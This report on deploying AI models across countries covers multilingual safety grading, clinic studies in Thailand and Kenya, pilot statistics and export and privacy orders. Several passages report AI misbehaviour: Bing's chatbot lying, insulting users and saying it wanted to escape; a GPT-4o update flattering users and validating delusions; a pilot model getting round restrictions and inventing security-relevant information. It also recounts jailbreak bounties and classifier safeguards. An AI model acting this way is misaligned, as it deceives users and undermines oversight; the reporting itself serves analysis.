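Researchers usually have another language model grade the replies, because there are too many for people to read. Vij and colleagues compared the model's grades with those of human reviewers. The two differed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the grading model accepted the reply.

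The grader also missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of a reply, although Farsi speakers may find it impolite to open with a refusal. In one case, a model refused to reveal defence secrets but suggested sharing such information over messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, and the grader did not flag the reply. The grader could also be too strict. It accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who used illegal ammunition but rejected the Farsi version, in which the hero had an Afghan name.

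Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had 18 bilingual reviewers check 3,000 replies that GPT-4o had graded as safe, unsafe, refused or ambiguous. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers and GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If both used the four labels about as often as GPT-4o did overall, they would agree by chance 34% of the time, so a kappa of 0.64 means they agreed on about 76% of replies. The reviewers' agreement with one another was only slightly better, at 0.67, which suggests that many replies were hard for anyone to classify. With this much noise, a three-point gap between two languages could come from the grader, though a 40-point gap is convincing.

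A test can measure the wrong thing even if its grading is perfect. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks mostly check whether a model refuses, so they can miss a model that goes along with a user's dangerous belief, such as the belief that a herbal remedy can replace insulin.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Some of the best-known evidence about moving an AI tool to a new place comes from Google's image classifier, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such a system with human graders on 25,326 "gradable" images (those clear enough to judge) from Thailand's national screening programme.

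Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, and found that conditions there affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. A dark room or an old camera, for example, can produce an image that the system rejects, and nurses can't see only the patients whose photographs come out well. If a patient has to travel to a hospital for another examination because of a rejected image, the clinic gains nothing from the model's accuracy on clear images.

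A tool can also become less useful because the patients are different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model detects 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. In a specialist hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, it flags 220 of every 1,000 patients, and 180 of them are ill. In a village clinic where only 2% have it, the model flags 67 of every 1,000, and only 18 are ill. The proportion of correct warnings falls from 82% to 27%, though the model's error rates are the same. Nurses who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. If the new patients also differ in other ways from those in the training data, the error rates themselves can get worse.

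A later field study in Thailand had more encouraging results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and the system identified sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. A system that performs well in the laboratory can therefore also perform well in clinics. However, 31.5% of patients were referred, some because of an unusable image or poor eyesight rather than a diagnosis from the photograph.

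Specialists also checked every image to protect patients, so the study couldn't show how much work the system would save or what would happen without the specialists. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, says the findings about delivering care are more valuable than the accuracy figure and that important questions remain.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

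Penda Health, which runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to its patient records. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The model read an officer's notes and suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The model's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 115 replies (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Officers adopted 67 of these at least partly in their final notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. In 118 other visits, the advice dealt with a risk in the officer's original notes.

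A few of the mistakes were unlikely to have happened elsewhere. The model took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision, but the officers use it for "fair general condition". It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. But only three of the harmful recommendations were unsuitable for cultural or local reasons, compared with 54 that involved the wrong medicine and 37 that overlooked an important possible diagnosis. Most of the danger in these clinics came from ordinary medical errors that a good test could have looked for anywhere.

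Penda then introduced a version that gave advice automatically, with instructions based on Kenya's national guidelines. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this version with 103 officers and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. That result was consistent with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, and the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

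The officers in Kenya did not reliably accept the tool's good advice and reject the bad, which developers often count on users to do. Doctors reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most urgent warnings and judged only 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Officers fully followed 195 of the 1,000 warnings, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The doctors thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases.

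These studies measure how the tool performed in Kenya, which is what a clinic there needs to know. They don't measure how much worse it performed than in a richer country, because nobody ran the same tool in one for comparison. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer ones may make fewer medical errors.

### What a developer can test before it enters a country

A developer can have local experts list the likely harms and write prompts from scratch, including slang, mixed languages and local abbreviations. It can pair each harmful request with a harmless one, as Neuwinger and colleagues did, and have several native speakers mark a sample of the replies. Local organisations can check facts such as helpline numbers and voting rules. The developer should also test the finished product with its filters on. IMDA moved towards this kind of testing with its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*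 (2026), in which over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for leaks of private data from AI applications.

Health researchers have built tests for local settings. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, made a similar comparison using 507 Kenyan cases. Their panels of doctors scored each answer for accuracy and for how well it suited local conditions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

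*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the institutes' joint exercise because Kenya's team did not choose the models or define the measures, although it marked the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them. A local team in that position can find mistakes in a test but has little say in what the test covers.

The number of prompts also limits what a test can show. If a model fails none of *n* independent prompts, the developer can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. A hundred prompts without a failure still allow a rate of almost 3%, or up to 300 bad answers in 10,000 similar requests. Lowering the limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 prompts without a failure. Reworded versions of the same few requests do not count as new evidence because they are not independent.

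Some things can be learned only after local people start using the model. Vij and colleagues' Farsi prompts were in formal language, but people may chat in a substantially different, informal style. Take-up can also vary between sites with the same software. In July 2024, officers at one Penda clinic used the tool in 29% of consultations, and officers at another used it in 54%. Later that year, seven of the 16 clinics passed 60%. A developer can limit access at first and have staff who know the language read a sample of conversations, subject to privacy rules. In the first week, they might notice an abbreviation like "FGC" that a test author in another country would probably never think to include.

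## What pilots show before general release

A pilot, in a new country or at home, gives a developer a record of people using the model for their own purposes, which a test written in advance can't provide. But the record covers only the people in the pilot, for as long as it ran, and general release brings in other users.

### What changes when a pilot ends

| What changes | What a pilot can miss | Other ways to look for it |
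|---|---|---|
| More users | Rare failures | A longer pilot, or a gradual release |
| Less careful users | Harm from trusting a wrong answer | Recruiting ordinary people as well as enthusiasts |
| Longer use | Dependence on the model, or faults late in a long conversation | Following the same users for months |
| More determined abusers | New ways round the safeguards | Paying outsiders to attack the model |
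| Less support per user | Problems that the pilot's staff fixed by hand | A last stage with only the usual support |

Pilots are good at finding common faults. If a model fails in one of every 1,000 sessions, a pilot of 100,000 sessions will contain about 100 failures, including kinds nobody thought to test for. Serious failures are usually much rarer, so a pilot can miss them.

### How much a clean pilot proves

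The 3/*n* limit for test prompts also applies to sessions in a pilot, and it is easy to derive. Suppose every session has the same small chance *p* of a serious failure, and that one session doesn't affect another. The chance that *n* sessions all pass without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean pilot, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

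The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were higher, a pilot of this size would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

In an invented example, a pilot has 100,000 sessions and no failures, so the upper bound is 3 failures per 100,000 sessions. If the model has 10 million sessions a day after general release, that bound is about 300 failures a day. The real number could be zero, but the pilot can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million sessions without a failure, or almost six years at 100,000 sessions a week.

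The developer needs a separate limit for each kind of failure, because it might tolerate 300 rude replies a day but not 300 pieces of advice that put someone in hospital.

The bound also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice only one in five, the same clean pilot is consistent with up to 1,500 failures a day. Some failures also depend more on the person than on the session. For example, the model might encourage a vulnerable person's delusions. If the 100,000 sessions came from 1,000 people, the pilot tested only 1,000 cases of this risk, and up to 0.3% of users could be susceptible, or 30,000 people out of 10 million.

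### When later users are different

Even a correct bound applies only to people like those in the pilot. The overall failure rate is an average over groups of users:

failure rate = Σ (w₉ × p₉)

Here w₉ is group *g*'s share of all sessions and p₉ is the failure rate in that group's sessions. General release changes the shares. The next table continues the invented example, with a group of abusers whom the developer's vetting kept out of the pilot.

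| Group | Failure rate | Sessions in the pilot | Sessions a day after release | Failures a day after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 9,990,000 | About 10 |
| Determined abusers | 1 in 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

This pilot has a 90% chance of showing no failures. After release, the model fails about 1,010 times a day, more than three times the supposed upper bound of 300. Extending the pilot with the same kind of users would make the bound less accurate. Ten million sessions without a failure would lower it to three failures a day, although the true figure would still be about 1,010.

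A developer can correct for some differences between a pilot's users and the public. If teenagers make up 5% of the pilot's users but will be 20% of users after general release, the developer can give their sessions more weight. It can't do this for a group that was absent from the pilot. Abusers also learn from one another, so the model may fail more often in their sessions once somebody posts a method that works.

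### Bing in India

Microsoft tested an AI chatbot for its Bing search engine in India in late 2022. Users there were already complaining in November about the kind of behaviour that made the chatbot notorious three months later, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Futurism reported that a Microsoft spokesperson later seemed to confirm the testing.

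Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot more widely in February 2023, though still only to a limited group. Fortune (2023) reports that the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It insulted other users and lied to them. OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had warned Microsoft before the launch, according to Business Today (2023). Microsoft capped conversations at five turns because the trouble tended to start in long ones, and it needed several months to make longer conversations reliable again.

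It is less certain whether the Indian test had clearance when it began. Microsoft says it and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review advanced models before first release, and that GPT-4 went through this review. But an investigation by The New Yorker, as summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Both accounts could be true if the review came after the test had started. The New Yorker relied on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, so its claim is better supported than a rumour, though less firmly established than the test itself.

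If the complaints were typical, the pilot gave warning of the problems well before the wider launch. Microsoft either missed the warnings or did not think them serious enough to delay the launch. Outsiders could not challenge the company about them because, as Semafor noted, it did not at first disclose the Indian test or what it had learned there.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the new version had become more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users had found it supporting "outright delusions and destructive ideas".

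The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks, including automated tests, and the small group of users who tried the new version alongside the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and trusted the favourable numbers. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

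The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so adding more users would not necessarily have helped. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model led one user in 10,000 into a harmful decision each week. That would be 50,000 people, but a week's trial with 20,000 users would include only about two of them, and both might have rated the conversation highly.

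Developers also change models after release. Willison (2025) noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had been through five major updates since its launch. A pilot of the original model provides little evidence of how eager to please a later version will be, so each major update needs some evidence of its own. OpenAI said that in future it would let testers' misgivings block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

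### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to the cyber defenders in Project Glasswing. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said it did not plan to make that model generally available, but eventually wanted all its users to be able to safely deploy models of the same class. It later invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water and telecoms companies. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

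Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June and was the company's first model of that class for the general public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5 the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that both models have the same weights. They have different safeguards, so Anthropic could release the model to the public and still restrict access to some of its abilities.

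The most important new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers. They screen for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and work on building advanced AI. Anthropic's apps switch any request that a classifier catches to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so that staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

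Anthropic made the classifiers broad to release the model sooner. Most questions about biology or chemistry, including harmless ones, went to Opus 4.8. In the company's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any switching. With a hypothetical 10 million sessions a day, that could still affect up to 500,000 sessions.

The Glasswing partners could tell Anthropic a lot about how useful the model was, but little about whether these safeguards would work. They had been chosen because they were unlikely to misuse the model, and they needed the hacking skills that the classifiers were designed to block. Anthropic instead invited outsiders to attack the safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find, spent more than 1,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request.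 The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

The 3/*n* rule does not apply to those 1,000 hours, because attackers don't try methods at random and can share the first one that succeeds. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them take enough time and resources that staff can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

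Monitoring of a pilot among the company's own staff also showed the model getting round restrictions to finish a task, interpreting its instructions too loosely and making up information that could have mattered for security. In one case, several copies working on mathematics problems used aggressive tactics against one another over shared resources. The monitoring found no openly malicious actions or long-term deception.

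Evidence from pilots is valuable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's pilot had not shown frequent or new kinds of bad behaviour, and the company cited this as one reason to think that the model's awareness of being tested had not badly distorted its other results. But general release put the model into places the pilot had not covered, such as other AI companies and major governments. Anthropic rated its ability to monitor use there as a weak protection, though it still judged the overall risk from the model acting against people's intentions to be very low.

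Anthropic continued to make adjustments after the launch, and by 11 June had changed the safeguard on building advanced AI so that it, too, passed requests to an Opus model. A US government order later took Fable 5 offline for a time.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's pause

Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Carbon for 13 days. It opened the model to some cyber defenders on 28 October 2026 and planned to extend access to trusted partners through its Fairwind Program, but gave no date for anyone else, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Moon (2026) describes the earlier stage as a limited release to cybersecurity companies in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

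Thirteen days can give defenders a useful head start, which was one purpose of the early access to GLM-5.3 that Z.ai gave its partners. But a pilot of that length is too short to reveal harm that takes a month of regular use to develop, and security professionals are a poor guide to how a teenager or a fraudster will use the model. A developer should therefore decide separately whether defenders have had enough time and whether it has learned enough about the model.

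Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

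The six-week delay in the headlines is a separate measure that applies to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

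In June, Anthropic said its classifiers were robust enough to release Fable 5, but by November it did not think they were good enough for more capable models. Evidence that a safeguard works can therefore go out of date when the model improves, even if the safeguard is as good as before. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he wants compulsory rules to block the deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. For the current pause, Anthropic both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it.

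### Robotaxi permits

For comparison, regulators rather than developers can decide when a driverless taxi pilot ends. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The approvals cover particular areas, so expanding to another city can require a new review. Some other states have required much less.

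Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won permission on 10 August 2023 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

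Cruise later estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. The chance of driving that far without such a collision was 61% at a rate of one per 10 million miles (e^(−0.5)) and 95% at one per 100 million. A clean record over those miles would therefore have provided very little evidence about this danger.

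Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a much longer record. By June 2025 its cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimated that they had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. But this good average did not rule out a repeated mistake in one kind of situation. That autumn, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025.

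Robotaxi pilots have some advantages over chatbot pilots. A company can choose its first passengers but not the pedestrians and other drivers, so the cars encounter the general public from the start. Crashes also leave physical evidence, and regulators can compare how often the cars crash with how often human drivers do. When a chatbot gives someone bad advice, the harm may occur weeks later and far from the developer's servers, and nobody knows how often people would have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

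### What to decide before a pilot starts

A developer that waits until a pilot looks good is likely to be misled by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model averages two serious failures a week, and that its developer will end the pilot after the first week without any. Any given week has only a 13.5% chance of being free of serious failures, but the chance of at least one such week in ten is 77%, even though the model has not improved. The developer can prevent this by fixing the length of the pilot and the acceptable number of failures in advance.

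The table gives one possible set of conditions for a chatbot. The numbers are invented, and a medical tool would need stricter ones.

| Decide in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Who must approve the pilot | A safety board, before the first outside user, for each country |
| How much evidence is enough | 300,000 sessions with the final version, from at least 10,000 people |
| Who takes part | At least half recruited from the general public |
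| How long it lasts | Eight weeks, with some people using the model every day |
| What counts as a failure | A written list, including harm that users may not complain about |
| What happens after a serious failure | The pilot stops, and the count starts again after the repair |
| How to test against abuse | Paid attackers spend 2,000 hours on the finished product |
| What support users get | For the last two weeks, only what the public will get |

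If this pilot has no serious failures, the upper bound at 10 million sessions a day is about 100 failures a day. The developer could then open the model to a random 1% of the public for 30 days. If the resulting 3 million sessions also had no serious failures, the bound would fall to about 10 a day. Choosing people at random also reduces the differences between pilot users and later ones. It would do little to reveal abuse, because the sample may include too few abusers to find a method that works, and little to reveal harm that takes longer than a month to appear. The GPT-4o update shows that even a trial among ordinary users can miss a fault if the developer measures the wrong thing.

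The developer should also decide what would make it restrict access again and who can give the order. For a hosted model, the trigger might be a certain number of confirmed failures in a week or the discovery of a universal jailbreak. The person who gives the order should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

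## Launches, blocks and withdrawals country by country

Governments can restrict a model too, for reasons that vary by country. A developer entering a new country must follow its rules on privacy, harmful content and competition, and may store the new users' conversations abroad. The developer's home government may also want a say in which foreigners can use the model. In June 2026 the United States tried to keep foreigners from using two American models, and Americans lost access as well.

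### The US order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. It had told the government about the Fable launch several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials about a jailbreak that its researchers had found in Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

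Anthropic received the order at 5.21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 pm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Older Anthropic models stayed available.

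### Deemed exports and remote access

US export law covers technology as well as goods, and it can apply when nothing leaves the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, explains in *Deemed exports* that a deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the person's home country. A Texas company that shows controlled designs to a German engineer on a work visa, for example, may need the same licence as for sending them to Germany. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents.

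Lutnick's order covered both users abroad and foreigners in the United States. It was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a rule against supplying the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against foreigners of every nationality.

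It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a release of technology, while a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau itself had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

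The government could reply that a model's answers transfer technology abroad. A foreign laboratory could collect enough of them to train its own model by distillation. An answer might also contain information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, and Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks export law arguably covers such an answer. But the order restricted entire models, not just dangerous answers. The Harvard essay adds that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, although experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

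Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit did not resolve whether the order was lawful.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows only a device's approximate location, so Anthropic could not use it to distinguish a Canadian working in Chicago from an American colleague in the same office.

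Business customers made the problem harder. A company may connect a model to its sales software or to a coding agent and let hundreds of employees use it through one account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that foreign staff might be using the models indirectly, through systems that sent requests automatically.

Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic at risk of breaching the order. For example, if Fable 5 had 10 million foreign users and a check caught 99% of them (both numbers are invented), it would have missed 100,000 people, each of whom could have put the company in breach. Mythos 5 was easier to restore selectively because Anthropic already knew which organisations were using it.

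### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had found a serious jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and called the order a reluctant last resort. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

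Another official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. This is a different argument, for giving defenders a head start, and patching one jailbreak would not fully address it.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic also objected to the process, though it accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear and fair procedures. It argued that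 if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release new models.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published later, reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the reported technique gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have, so its marginal risk was close to zero.

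These results do not show how much further someone could have taken the technique. With more work, a bypass that produces a harmless answer today might produce a dangerous one. The best test would be to try using it for something that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such ability and that government testers at CAISI found its safeguards extremely strong, but Anthropic had much to gain from that conclusion. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since a shutdown would hurt a company it part-owns.

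In July the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by several departments, and said that none was required.

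Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That history is a reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show the security concern was false.

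### Clearance, withdrawal and conditions

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. He kept the right to change the list at any time and left Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 was still blocked even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes sense if the danger depends on who the users are, because Fable 5 was for the general public.

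The department withdrew the order altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

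Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for their research.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would have scored low on the first criterion, and an agreed scale could have given the company and the government common criteria for debating its severity.

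The shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them to protect software. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a range of responses instead, from a patch and extra monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the US power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. A European hospital or bank has to consider the risk of losing a model because of a foreign government's decision, even if the model itself is harmless.

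### Shorter cases and what triggered them

Most national restrictions have had little to do with hacking. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

| Case | What was under review | Who decided | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Use of personal data, notices to users, age checks | Data protection authority | About four weeks offline | Clearer notices, a way to object to training on one's data, an age check |
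| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | What data the app collected and where it went | Data protection authority | Two days from first questions to order | DeepSeek had to stop processing Italians' data |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Transfers of data abroad without consent | Privacy regulator | No new downloads for 72 days | New privacy policy, and an end to one transfer of users' prompts |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Communications ministry | About three weeks | Promised safeguards, with continued checks |
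| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | The same | Communications regulator | 12 days | New limits on image editing |
| Google's Bard in the EU, 2023 | Privacy documents | Google, after questions from Ireland's regulator | Nearly four months behind the US | More information and controls for users |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU, 2024–25 | Competition law | Apple | About five months behind the US | Apple launched the main features |

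### Privacy orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT users in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. Shortly before the order, a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and some payment details. In April the authority set out what OpenAI had to change, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The company said it would appeal.

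In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found the answer wholly inadequate and ordered an immediate halt. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had installed it still had it.

DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025. Existing users could still use it. The country's privacy regulator found that the app had sent users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and the app returned to the stores on 28 April.

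These authorities were protecting personal data, and in their orders they did not assess whether the models could help someone build a weapon. A developer could meet all their demands without changing a model's weights.

### Grok and sexualised images

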